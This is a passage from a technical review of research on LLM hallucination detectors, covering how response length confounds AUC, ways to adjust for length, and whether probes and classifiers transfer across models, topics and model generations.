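In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on human-labelled RAGTruth responses from three models. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in a response predicted hallucination better than any of the scores, with an AUC of 0.75. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest.

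The team then calculated an AUC within each fifth. The average AUC for token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. It stayed above 0.5 because responses in the same fifth still differ somewhat in length.

Results for the other scores varied by model. The probability of the whole response and Claim-Conditioned Probability had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth for Mistral 7B, so length cannot explain their success on that model. For both Llama 2 models, their AUCs were close to chance or below it. A third score, which adds up attention weights over the response, had an overall AUC of 0.69 for Llama 2 13B, but its AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 between fifths and was generally higher for longer responses.

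Matching goes further by choosing test items so that hallucinated and correct responses have similar lengths. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, gave four models questions and relevant passages. To produce false answers, they had a model make one small unsupported change, such as replacing a name, date or number or adding a plausible detail. They then matched true and false answers by word count. The true answers averaged 26 to 31 words.

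Across four models and two question sets, length alone had an AUC of 0.500 to 0.530 after length matching, while perplexity had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.91. Many of the planted errors were names and dates, so this is close to a length-controlled test of fabricated entities. It also shows that token probabilities can detect errors independently of response length.

However, editing an answer might have raised its perplexity even if the edit added no error. The model wrote the true answers in response to the question and passages, and the team calculated perplexity given the same text. The model wrote the false answers in response to an instruction to change something, which the team left out when calculating perplexity. Having the model reword the true answers without adding errors would show how much editing alone raises perplexity.

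Perplexity did much worse on errors that people had marked in RAGTruth's question-answering section, with an average AUC of 0.584. In two tests where the model had only one passage to work from, perplexity had AUCs of 0.285 and 0.200, so unsupported answers tended to look more probable than supported ones. Each test had only 100 answers, and in the second only seven were supported, but the results show that removing the effect of length does not by itself make a detector reliable.

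### Adjusting for length statistically

Matching responses by length discards those without a close match, while statistical adjustment keeps every response but depends on assumptions about how scores change with length.

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after accounting for a third. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, applied it to a confidence score that is higher when the first meaningful token of a short answer has lower entropy. The score averaged an AUC of 0.820 across three models and two question sets, compared with 0.793 for agreement among ten sampled answers.

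This score reads a single token, so it cannot rise through adding or taking a maximum over more tokens. It could still follow length indirectly if the model is less confident when it starts a long answer. To check, Gabriel and Wang calculated

partial correlation = (r_SL − r_SC × r_LC) ÷ √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_LC²))

Here S is the confidence score, L is the length of the answer, C is whether the answer is correct, and each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of them. Before the adjustment, the correlation between confidence and length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. Afterwards it was between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, but it remained at −0.17 and −0.18 for two of the three models on TriviaQA.

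The score has little connection with length beyond what correctness explains, at least on PopQA. This result comes from comparing answers that are equally correct, so it doesn't show how well confidence predicts correctness among answers of the same length, which is what matters for a detector. Measuring that would require a length-controlled AUC, which holds length constant instead of correctness.

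Regression adjustment does this by predicting each score from length and keeping only the difference:

adjusted score = score − score predicted from length

An AUC calculated from the length-adjusted scores excludes any linear relationship between the detector's scores and response length. Althoubi, Vashurin and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction of this kind after finding that scores intended to be independent of length still varied with it. They also warned that a linear correction may not be enough for multi-step reasoning tasks.

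Adjusting a score for length in the wrong way can replace one bias with another. For GPT-2, Dahlem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between response length and one attention-based score. Dividing the score by the square root of the length changed the correlation to −0.61, so longer responses, which had tended to score higher, now tended to score lower.

Dahlem and colleagues' own measure combines grouping with regression:

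1. Sort the responses into groups of similar length, each with the same number of responses.
2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and keep the difference.
3. Calculate the AUC within each group.
4. Average these AUCs, weighting each group by its number of pairs of hallucinated and correct responses.

They use the fewest groups for which every group has at least 25 such pairs and the scores have almost no remaining correlation with length.

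Without the second step, the result would be the share of pairs of similar-length responses that the detector orders correctly. In the earlier example, there are 226 × 774 = 174,924 pairs of short responses and 923 × 77 = 71,071 pairs of long ones, so their weights are 0.71 and 0.29. If a detector has an AUC of 0.80 on the short responses and 0.60 on the long ones, its length-controlled AUC is 0.74. A detector that uses only length has a length-controlled AUC of 0.50.

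In Dahlem and colleagues' tests, controlling for length lowered AUCs by up to 0.28. One attention score for the small model Pythia 160M lost 0.13 on HaluEval, and scores based on hidden states typically lost about 0.09. The AUC for the entropy of the output tokens hardly changed. The best attention score still had a length-controlled AUC of 0.84 on HaluEval, but AUCs on TruthfulQA were mostly close to chance.

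The 0.84 calls for some caution, partly because the team reversed any score whose AUC was below 0.5, as OpenHalDet does. A more serious problem is that HaluEval has very few long correct answers or short hallucinated ones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from answers of middling length, and no adjustment can show how a detector would treat long correct answers. Dahlem and colleagues call the HaluEval results their most confounded for this reason.

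### When length is real evidence

Someone deciding which responses to check would be right to start with the long ones. In the example with a 5% fabrication rate, a response with 50 entities is four times as likely to contain a fabrication as one with 5. Removing length from the detector would make it worse at picking which responses to check.

Length may also reflect a question's difficulty. When Janiak and colleagues rewrote trivia questions to make them vaguer, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4%, and both correct and incorrect answers became longer. Althoubi's results also suggest that length can help predict whether an answer is correct. Althoubi graded answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions by exact match, so long explanations could not affect the grade directly, but length still had an AUC of 0.965 on one benchmark. Part of that AUC could come from responses that reached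 the 32,768-token limit before giving an answer, since these would be both very long and wrong.

But the relationship between length and correctness depends on the instructions. When Janiak and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, accuracy was 69.7%, and incorrect answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When they asked for detailed answers, accuracy fell to 60.4%, and correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average length (197.1 and 196.9). A detector that relied on length would therefore stop working after such a change in the instructions, even with the same model and questions.

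Adjusting for length can also remove information unrelated to the bias. Suppose a detector counts the invented entities in each response perfectly. Its AUC is 1, because every response with a fabrication has a count of at least one and every other response has a count of zero. With a 5% fabrication rate, the average count is 0.25 in the short responses and 2.5 in the long ones. The table shows what happens when regression adjustment subtracts these averages.

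| Response | Invented entities | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | −0.25 |
| Short | 1 | 0.75 |
| Long | 0 | −2.5 |
| Long | 1 | −1.5 |
| Long | 2 | −0.5 |
| Long | 3 | 0.5 |

A long response with one or two invented entities now ranks below a short response with none. About half of the long responses that contain a fabrication have only one or two, so the AUC of this perfect detector falls from 1 to 0.63. Comparing responses only with others of the same length would have left the AUC at 1.

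When the number of errors rises with length, grouping or matching responses by length is safer than fitting a single regression to all of them. Another option is to train one simple classifier on length alone and a second on length and the detector's score, then compare their AUCs on new responses. If the detector only measures length, the second classifier will do no better. This comparison treats length as valid evidence, so any improvement shows what the detector adds to it.

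The ordinary AUC is relevant for a system that decides which responses to send to a person, provided the test has the same mix of lengths and questions as real use. But the length-controlled AUC is better evidence for the claim that hidden states or repeated samples reveal fabrication.

### Length when scoring entities

Scoring entities instead of responses removes the main problem. If each entity has a 5% chance of being invented whatever the length of the response, response length has an AUC of 0.5 for entities, compared with 0.86 for the responses that contain them. The arithmetic behind that 0.86 therefore cannot explain Obeso and colleagues' results on long answers.

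Response length can affect the AUC if fabrication rates differ between long and short answers. A model might write more about familiar topics and invent less, or it might add invented details after running out of things it has learned. Long answers also contribute more entities to the test, so they influence the AUC more.

Entity length affects the score more directly than response length does, because the span-max rule takes the highest token score and longer names have more chances of a high one. Suppose each token of a genuine entity independently has a 2% chance of scoring above a threshold. A two-token name would then be wrongly flagged about 4% of the time, and a twelve-token phrase about 22% of the time.

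A scoring rule that favours longer items would raise the AUC if fabricated items tend to be longer than genuine ones. That is plausible in Obeso and colleagues' data, where some of the labelled items are whole phrases. Averaging the token scores would remove this advantage but dilute the signal when only one or two tokens are wrong. A simple check is to calculate the AUC using only the number of tokens in each entity as the score, then measure the probe's performance among entities with the same number of tokens.

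Position can have a similar effect. In HalluEntity, errors were more common towards the end of a sentence, so a detector could get a higher AUC if its scores simply rise with position. Mistakes early in a long answer can also lead the model to invent later details that fit them. A baseline for entity-level tests should therefore include the entity's position in its sentence and in the answer, its length, and the length of the whole response.

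Brzezinka matched real and invented Polish names for length and ran the probes before the model began to answer, so length cannot explain those results. But the names came from the prompt, so the results don't settle the question for names that a model invents itself. Researchers could test those by matching real and invented entities in the model's long answers for length, which would need no new labels.

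## Whether detectors work on models they were not built with

Developers release new language models every few months, and labelling text from each one is expensive. A detector is much more useful if it also works on a held-out model, meaning one whose outputs played no part in developing it. Researchers test this in three ways, and a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the others:

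- The detector scores text from a model other than the one its developers used.
- The detector learns from several models' text, and its developers test it on a model that contributed none.
- The detector learns only from existing models, and its developers test it on models released later.

Detectors that check outside records avoid most of this problem, because a library catalogue lists the same books whichever model wrote the reference. CiteTracer could check references from rejected conference papers without information about which models produced them. The problem matters more for detectors that rely on wording, probabilities or hidden states, which can all differ between models.

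### How a probe reads another model's text

A probe's weights fit only one model's hidden states. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B, and even when two models have the same size, numbers in the same position generally represent different things. To score another model's text, researchers therefore run the text through the probe's own model:

1. One model, the writer, answers the question.
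2. Software divides the answer into the tokens of a second model, the reader. The two models may split "Renwick-Hale" differently, so the software also has to move each entity's label to the new tokens.
3. The reader processes the question and answer without writing anything, which produces a hidden state for every token.
4. The reader's probe scores the hidden states, and the span-max rule turns the token scores into entity scores.

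This takes more compute than running a probe on the model that wrote the text. But outsiders can't get the hidden states of closed commercial models, so this is their only way to use a probe on those models' outputs.

The reader model's hidden states contain no information about how the writer model generated the text. If the writer model guessed the name Tobias Renwick-Hale, the probe can detect the guess only if the name also produces unusual hidden states in the reader model. The probe may also flag a real supervisor as invented if the writer model learned about him from a document missing from the reader model's training data.

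### Five models reading one another

Obeso and colleagues tested every combination of their five models as writer and reader. They trained each LoRA probe only on its own model's answers, unlike their main probes. AUCs on another model's text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the reader's own text. They conclude that the probes mostly detect general features of factual accuracy, not signals specific to the writer.

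Probes on larger reader models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. This may be because larger models store more facts, but their LoRA adapters also have more trainable weights, and the team did not control for this difference.

Every reader did worse on text from larger writers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger writer may include correct facts that a smaller reader never learned. Labeling errors could also explain this. If a larger writer fabricates less, Claude's false alarms lower the highest possible AUC by more, even if the real errors are no harder to find.

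The test also changed little besides the model that wrote the answers. All five models answered the same test prompts, and Claude labelled every answer. A probe that had learned which topics produce errors, or which real entities Claude tends to reject, could use that information on all five. The models also came out within about eight months of one another, so their training data probably overlapped a great deal. The small losses show that changing the model that writes the answers matters little when everything else stays the same.

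Even so, the result counts against the idea that probes mainly detect uncertainty that exists only in the writer's hidden states. If they did, reading the text through another model should have reduced detection performance much more. The result is easier to explain if the reader's hidden states reflect whether the reader has information about the name or would have had to guess at the same point. This would also explain why larger readers do better.

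### Claims from larger and commercial models

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a new topic as well as a new writer model. They trained the probes on answers to LongFact prompts and tested them on biographies of 30 people. GPT-4o mini split each answer into short claims, and the reader model processed each claim separately. The probe then used the reader model's hidden state at one token, usually the last, to estimate whether the claim was true.

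The table shows the AUCs. The first entry in each row is for a reader's own text, and dashes mark combinations with no published result.

| Reader | Llama 3.2 3B text | Llama 3.1 8B text | Llama 3.1 70B text | Llama 3.1 405B text | GPT-4o mini text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
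| Llama 3.1 405B | – | – | – | 0.758 | 0.708 |

The 8B and 70B readers had slightly higher AUCs on the 405B model's claims than the 405B model's own probe did. With only 30 people in the test, the differences may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the writer's own hidden states help. This is not very surprising, because even when the reader and writer are the same model, it reads a reworded claim in isolation, and the probe never uses the hidden states from the original writing.

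The probes did worse on GPT-4o mini, which comes from a different developer. The 405B reader lost 0.05 compared with its own text, and the 3B reader lost 0.10. Han and colleagues also used claims by three older commercial systems, which people had labelled for the FActScore project:

| Reader | InstructGPT text | ChatGPT text | PerplexityAI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
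| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.701 | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.551 |

Here the 70B reader did worse than the 8B reader on all three systems, so the advantage of larger readers isn't consistent. Every reader did worst on PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering. Its errors may come more often from misusing a source than from inventing a fact, and a misused fact can look familiar.

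These AUCs are for claims, so they are not directly comparable with the entity AUCs of Obeso and colleagues. But they suggest that AUC can fall by more than 0.04 when the model that wrote the text, its developer and the topic all change.

### Training on other models' text

Another way to avoid labelling a new model's answers is to train its probe on text that is already labelled. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The probe's AUCs were within 0.02 of those for a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. This could save a lot of money, but they made the comparison for only one pair of models.

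In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran a larger, leave-one-model-out test with the 69,557 citations and the classifier of citation features described earlier. Naser trained the classifier on citations from nine models, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each model had been the one left out.

| Held-out model | AUC | Average precision | Citations labelled hallucinated |
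|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.916 | 0.871 | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.893 | 0.870 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.888 | 0.707 | 11.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 48.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.882 | 0.842 | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.866 | 0.711 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.836 | 0.689 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.761 | 0.612 | 23.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.739 | 0.764 | 56.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.672 | 0.659 | 47.2% |

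The classifier's mean AUC is 0.834, but this is a poor guide to its performance on any particular model. Its AUC is above the mean for seven models and well below it for the other three. For references from Kimi K2.5, the AUC is 0.672.

Holding Kimi out explains only part of its low score. Naser reports that it lowered Kimi's AUC by 0.135, which implies an AUC of about 0.81 when the training data includes Kimi's own citations. Most of the information the classifier lacked was therefore specific to Kimi and absent from the nine other models' citations.

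The models rank differently on average precision because that measure depends on the base rate. Haiku 4.5 has a higher average precision than GPT-5 mini, despite a much lower AUC.

Holding out one model also leaves its close relatives in the training data. For each pair of models, Naser measured overlap as the number of titles both cited divided by the number either cited. The overlap was 0.54 for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano and 0.31 for the two Llama 4 models, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for most pairs. Haiku 4.5, which had the second-lowest AUC, had an overlap of at most 0.132 with any other model. Shared titles may make some models easier to score, but they can't fully explain the differences in AUC, since GPT-5 nano's AUC was only 0.761 even though it was in the pair with the largest overlap.

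The test also keeps the same prompts, labelling method and lists of candidate papers, so recognising references copied from those lists would help a detector on the held-out model too.

### Adapting a detector to a new model

Detectors based on token probabilities are hard to transfer between models because vocabularies differ in size. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, avoided this problem by sorting the probabilities at each step and keeping the highest 1,000. Their detector, LOS-Net, is a small neural network that takes these sorted lists as input, along with the probability and rank of each generated token. It can therefore process output from any model that provides enough probabilities.

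LOS-Net did not beat simple scores, such as the average token probability, when it scored answers from a model absent from its training data. The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were answering general questions, answering questions about film roles, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

The team then fine-tuned LOS-Net on the new model. The fine-tuned detector beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 combinations of models and tasks. It also beat a version trained only on the new model in 16 of 18, so the earlier training on a different model helped. But this is not a test on an unseen model, because the detector was fine-tuned on the same model it was tested on.

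LOS-Net did transfer to other models without fine-tuning when the task was instead to decide whether a model's training data included a passage from a book. This is little evidence that fabrication detectors transfer, because text seen in training may leave similar traces in the probabilities of many models.

### How pooling models inflates an AUC

Testing a detector on several models at once can raise its AUC without any improvement in detection. If one model fabricates far more often than another, the detector can do well just by recognising which model wrote each item.

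Suppose a test contains 1,000 citations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1,000 from GPT-5 mini, with the hallucination rates that Naser reports.

| Writer | Hallucinated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 568 | 432 |
| GPT-5 mini | 114 | 886 |

A detector that flags every citation from Haiku and none from GPT-5 mini catches 568 of 682 hallucinated citations (83%) and wrongly flags 432 of 1,318 real ones (33%). Its AUC is 0.75, even though it cannot distinguish a real citation from a hallucinated one by the same model.

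In 56% of the pairs, the hallucinated citation comes from Haiku and the real one from GPT-5 mini, so the order is correct. In 39%, both come from the same model and tie. In the other 5%, the order is wrong.

A classifier can benefit from this without being told which model wrote an answer. Models differ in answer length, in how they abbreviate author names and in how often they write "et al.", and any of these differences could reveal the model.

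Across all ten models in Naser's data, scoring each citation only by the overall hallucination rate of the model that wrote it gives an AUC of 0.63, slightly higher than the 0.619 for the best single feature in the classifier. When Naser trained and tested the classifier on citations from all ten models, its AUC was 0.876, but some of that performance may come from recognising which model wrote each citation.

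Naser attributes the fall from 0.876 to 0.834 in the leave-one-model-out test to patterns specific to each model. But each AUC in that test is computed on citations from a single model, so recognising which model wrote a citation cannot help. Losing that help could therefore explain part of the fall, even if the classifier separates each model's real and hallucinated citations equally well in both tests.

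*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combines 31 measures of a model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when someone rephrases the question. The method's full name includes "cross-model", but all the data come from Mistral 7B, and the team leaves tests on other models to future work.

The detector had an AUC of 0.812 on a mixture of seven question sets. When the team trained and tested it on each set separately, the AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. Smaller training sets probably account for some of the difference, but hallucination rates also varied from 27% to 85% between the sets. A score that used only the name of the question set would have an AUC of about 0.78, based on the sizes the team lists for the seven sets. (These add up to 6,017 questions, not the stated total of 7,617.)

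Bera and colleagues rescaled each feature separately within each question set, which removes differences between the averages but may not hide which set a question came from. After rescaling, a feature with only a few possible values takes different values in each set, and decision trees can learn to recognise them. The simple scores used for comparison were not trained, so they could not benefit from these differences. The improvement of about 0.22 over semantic entropy may come partly from pooling the question sets.

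The team's first look at another model also suggests that transfer will be difficult, because the average values of 7 of the 31 features differed more than threefold between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The team expects that rescaling the features with 50 to 100 unlabelled examples from each new model would recover most of the lost performance, but has not tested this.

### Changing the subject instead of the model

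A detector can also fail on the same model when the questions change. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied detectors that rely on a small number of neurons, the units inside a model's layers. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a separate classifier on each of six subjects, then tested every classifier on all six.

The average AUC was 0.783 on new questions about the same subject and 0.563 on other subjects. This loss of 0.220 is more than five times the largest typical loss Obeso and colleagues found when they changed the model that wrote the text.

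The subjects, however, were very different kinds of task, including answering trivia questions, classifying the tone of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. A hallucination meant a wrong answer, and on several tasks the model could be wrong without naming anything. The results could reflect changes in the form of the answer as much as in the subject.

The classifiers may also have learned accidental patterns. Each was trained on only about 1,000 questions, with hundreds of thousands of neurons available as inputs. When Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the training with different random seeds, the average overlap between the selected sets of neurons was only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical sets.

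Probes trained on more varied text lost less AUC when tested on other subjects. The LoRA probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did as well on medical questions as on LongFact. For Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues found that AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 when they trained on LongFact claims and tested on biographies, and from 0.86 to 0.71 when they trained on biographies and tested on LongFact. Training on biographies gave a higher AUC on the training subject but a lower one on the other subject, so a high AUC on one narrow subject is weak evidence that a detector will work on others.

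### Later generations of models

None of these studies trained a detector of fabricated entities only on older models and then tested it on newer ones. Naser's audit gives some indirect evidence because it includes successive models from two developers. The leave-one-model-out AUC fell from 0.916 for GPT-4o mini to 0.888 for GPT-5 mini, and from 0.893 for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 0.739 for Haiku 4.5.

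The pattern is similar across all ten models. The average AUC is 0.88 for the five released before August 2025 and 0.79 for the five released since. Ten models are too few to separate the effect of age from differences between developers. The training data for each test also included other recent models, so a classifier trained only on older models might do worse on new ones. Anyone could check this with the published citations, without new labels.

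Newer models may also make different kinds of errors. Of the citations labelled hallucinated, 37% from GPT-5 mini and 29% from GPT-5 nano only loosely resembled a real paper, compared with 1–3% from nearly every other model. A classifier trained mainly on slightly altered titles would have few examples of this kind in its training data.

Any detector that relies on familiarity also has a problem with recent entities. A newer writer model can mention people, books and events that appeared after the reader model's training data ended, and the reader model's probe may flag them even if they are real. The unknown-entity directions did this with recent songs in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues. Naser's classifier has a simpler version of this weakness because it measures a paper's age relative to 2025 and has another feature for future years. Without an update, it may treat a genuine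 later paper as suspicious.

There is least evidence for the largest current systems. Naser left out very large frontier models and those specialised in reasoning, partly because they might fabricate citations and refuse requests differently. Obeso and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70 billion parameters, and the 405-billion-parameter model that Han and colleagues used dates from 2024. An outsider checking text from a closed frontier model would have to run the probe on an open model, which is probably less capable. Results from the grid of five models suggest that detection is hardest when a small model reads text written by a large one.

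### What a sound held-out test requires

A convincing test would fix every part of the detector in advance and then change anything else it might have learned by accident:

- The test models should come from families absent from the training data, and at least some should be newer than the detector. If GPT-5 nano is the test model, GPT-5 mini should not be in the training data.
- The prompts should cover new topics and ask for information in new ways. Researchers should also report results without any citations or entities that appear in the training data.
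- The labels should come from a different method, with people checking a sample, so that the detector gets no credit for repeating labelling mistakes.
- The threshold should come from the development models and stay fixed.
- The results should include each model's AUC, recall, false positive rate and base rate, because an average or a pooled AUC can hide a failure.

The fixed threshold matters because AUC does not change when all of a new model's scores shift by the same amount. Suppose a detector's scores for genuine and fabricated entities follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.90, and its threshold flags 10% of genuine entities on the development models. The table shows the effect of shifting every score on a new model by half a standard deviation.

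| Scores on the new model | AUC | Genuine entities flagged | Fabricated entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.90 | 10% | 70% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 0.90 | 22% | 85% |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 0.90 | 4% | 51% |

Choosing a new threshold would restore the 10% rate, but that requires labelled genuine items from the new model. R@0.1 hides the same problem if researchers recalculate the threshold for every model they test.

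Even when a detector's true and false positive rates stay the same, its precision changes with the share of a model's claims that are false. In the biographies that Han and colleagues used, about 67% of Llama 3.2 3B's claims were false, compared with 29% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

Researchers should also report what data from the new model the detector was given before the test. The rescaling proposed in *BEACON* needs unlabelled answers, while LOS-Net needed further training on the new model to beat simple scores. Either step may be reasonable in practice, but a test that includes it doesn't show how the detector would perform when a new model is first released.

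The number of models limits what such a test can establish, however many items each one contributes. Naser's audit has 69,557 citations but only ten models. If an eleventh model were drawn at random from the same population, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the lowest of the ten, Kimi K2.5's 0.672. The chance could be higher for a new release if the lower scores of recent models reflect a trend.
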